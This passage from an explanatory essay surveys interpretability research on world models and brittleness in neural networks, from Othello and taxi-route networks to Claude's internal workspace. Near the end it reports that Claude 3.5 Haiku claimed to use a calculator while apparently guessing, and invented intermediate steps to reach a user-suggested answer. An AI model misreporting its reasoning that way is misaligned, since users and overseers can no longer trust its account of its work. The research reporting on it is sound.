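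This procedure is fairly general, since the same features handle different names and questions. However, a familiar name can activate the features for a known answer even when the model does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he had not written. His name had weakly activated those features. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer.

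MYCIN's list of bacteria had a similar weakness, as the cholera prescription showed. Claude's check is more flexible because it developed during training and covers far more names. In both systems, though, recognising a name can let the system answer without a good basis.

### The board inside an Othello network

A model might cope with new cases better if it stored reusable facts about a situation and updated them as the situation changed, instead of linking questions directly to answers. Researchers call such a set of facts an internal world model. They have mostly looked for world models in small networks trained on games or routes, where they can compare the network's internal state with the true situation.

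In Othello, a player places a disc on the board and turns over the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The network learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly, even when the researchers left about a quarter of the possible games out of training, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

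Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's internal states. When Li and colleagues changed those states to represent one disc as flipped, the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board, so its later steps use this internal representation of the board.

Later work suggests that the network tracks the board with many narrow rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* cites a 2024 analysis which found that the network relies on many heuristics to predict legal moves. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain corner and the opponent holds the next two squares in that row, those two discs change colour. A person would instead apply one rule to every line on the board.

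A network can therefore contain both special-case rules and a world model. The rules produce a shared description of the board, and the choice of a legal move depends on that description. These rules need not make the network brittle in Othello. The board has 64 squares and a fixed set of lines, so enough narrow rules could cover every position, as Chandrasekaran and Mittal's defence of compiled rules requires. Medicine and most of what people ask language models about are not bounded in this way.

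### Street maps and orbits

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested whether networks that give good directions have learned a coherent map. They trained transformers on lists of turns from taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns and usually reached the destination.

If two routes end at the same junction, a network with a correct map should allow the same onward turns after both. It should also distinguish junctions where different turns are possible. The networks often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map that best fitted one network's directions, it contained streets that don't exist, including some that would have had to pass over others. Forcing occasional detours sharply reduced the share of valid routes.

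The network gives excellent directions on normal journeys but recovers poorly from an unexpected turn, which looks very much like brittleness in an expert system. The training data was part of the cause. Networks trained on random drives learned better maps than those trained on efficient routes, probably because random drives include many odd turns. A taxi driver who had only taken the fastest route might also get lost after a road closure, but could look at the street signs.

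In a second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the movements of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the orbits accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, to see whether it would readily apply Newton's law of gravity. The law implied by its predictions was wrong and changed with the solar systems the researchers used.

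The network had learned where planets go without learning the principle that explains why, which fits the definition of shallow knowledge well. But the original task did not require it to represent forces. Kepler described planetary orbits accurately before Newton explained them, and a network trained only to predict positions might reasonably learn a description like Kepler's and nothing deeper. The result refutes the idea that accurate prediction guarantees a deeper theory. It is weaker evidence about models trained on text, whose training data includes Newton's law in many textbooks, so their difficulty would be applying the law when it was needed rather than discovering it.

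### Fractured representations

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues suggest that ordinary training may leave a network badly organised inside even when its outputs are perfect. They compared small networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people repeatedly chose pictures they liked and the site produced variations on them. The usual training algorithm produced the others by adjusting their weights until they drew the same pictures.

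The outputs were almost identical, but changing the weights affected the two networks differently. In the network from Picbreeder, adjusting a single weight could alter one meaningful part of the skull, such as the mouth, without affecting the rest. In the trained network, similar adjustments distorted the picture in ways that did not match its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because one idea, such as the skull's symmetry, is split into separate pieces, and entangled because pieces that should be independent affect each other. They suspect that large language models have the same problem and that it limits how well the models generalise.

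The obvious reply is that training a network to draw one skull does not reward it for learning that skulls have two matching halves. A language model is trained on millions of related texts, which favours reusing what it has learned. The clock network supports this reply, since ordinary training produced a compact, well-organised procedure once the network had to fit enough different examples with small weights. Claude's reuse of one addition step for sums and journal references also supports it.

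Other evidence supports the hypothesis. A model that stores a fact separately in each direction has a fractured representation of it, and so does one that links Dallas to Austin both directly and through Texas. Having two routes to an answer may help when one fails, but correcting only one could leave the model inconsistent. The hypothesis therefore describes some known faults well. Kumar's experiments can't show how common those faults are in large models, because a network that draws a skull is too different from one trained on much of the internet.

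### Larger models and written reasoning

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) argue that these models keep a small set of internal states that many processes can use. They borrow the term "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available for deliberate thought when the brain broadcasts it widely.

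Researchers find these states with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it measures how a small change in the model's internal state affects the words the model might write next or later. The tool averages this effect over a thousand varied prompts to separate a general tendency to mention a concept from the concept's use in one particular text. They can then apply the average to a new internal state and get a ranked list of words.

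When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, for example, the list included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. On other prompts, the list showed that the model had detected a bug in some code or identified what a protein does from its sequence. The lists are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they change to the word the model is about to output.

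Gurnee and colleagues report that a model with these states suppressed can still write fluently and make many simple inferences, but does poorly on more complex reasoning that it has to do internally. They also found that these states connect to the model's weights more broadly than other states, both where the model produces them and where it uses them. A general procedure needs such broad connections so that a later step can use an intermediate result without a separate connection for every way of producing it.

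But most of the model's activity is outside the workspace. If the account is right, a large model may use shared intermediate results for some problems and many automatic associations for the rest. Whether it fails on an unusual case could then depend on which kind of processing the case triggers. The researchers have not shown how often the workspace contains the right fact when a question is unfamiliar. The basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and the researchers think it captures the workspace incompletely.

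The lens could still help researchers testing the tetracycline rule find which states to swap. If a model advised against the drug for a child, they could first check whether "teeth" appeared among the active concepts.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the study from a neuroscience perspective. Anthropic revised its report partly in response to their questions. Whether Claude is conscious is irrelevant to brittleness, since a system could make its knowledge widely available without experiencing anything. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on subjective experience.

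Reasoning models are also difficult to study because they can write down an intermediate result and read it back. A diagram of how a model produces one token covers only a small part of a long solution. Lindsey and colleagues looked at some short written solutions by Claude 3.5 Haiku. For the square root of 0.64, the model did calculate the square root of 64, as its written steps showed. It could not work out the cosine of 23,423, and wrote that it had used a calculator but seems to have guessed. When a user suggested an answer to a similar problem, the model worked backwards and made up an intermediate value that would lead to that answer. A long chain of written reasoning could contain all three behaviors, so researchers would have to check its steps separately.

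Results from small networks carry over only partly to large models. Rotation is the best example, since researchers found it first in a one-layer network and then, in a less complete form, in language models with billions of weights. But the small network was trained thousands of times on a single task, under strong pressure to simplify, whereas a language model learns addition along with everything else. Nanda and colleagues warned that larger models use more circuits, and more complicated ones. The Manhattan and orbit networks also trained on only one kind of data, so their failures show what can go wrong even when a model predicts well, but not how often it does in a model with broader training.

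Size may help as well. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same internal features for different languages more often than a smaller, less capable model did, which makes a fact or method learned in English more likely to be available in French. This suggests that more capable models rely more on general representations, although the comparison covers only two models, and sharing features between languages is not the same as handling an unfamiliar problem.
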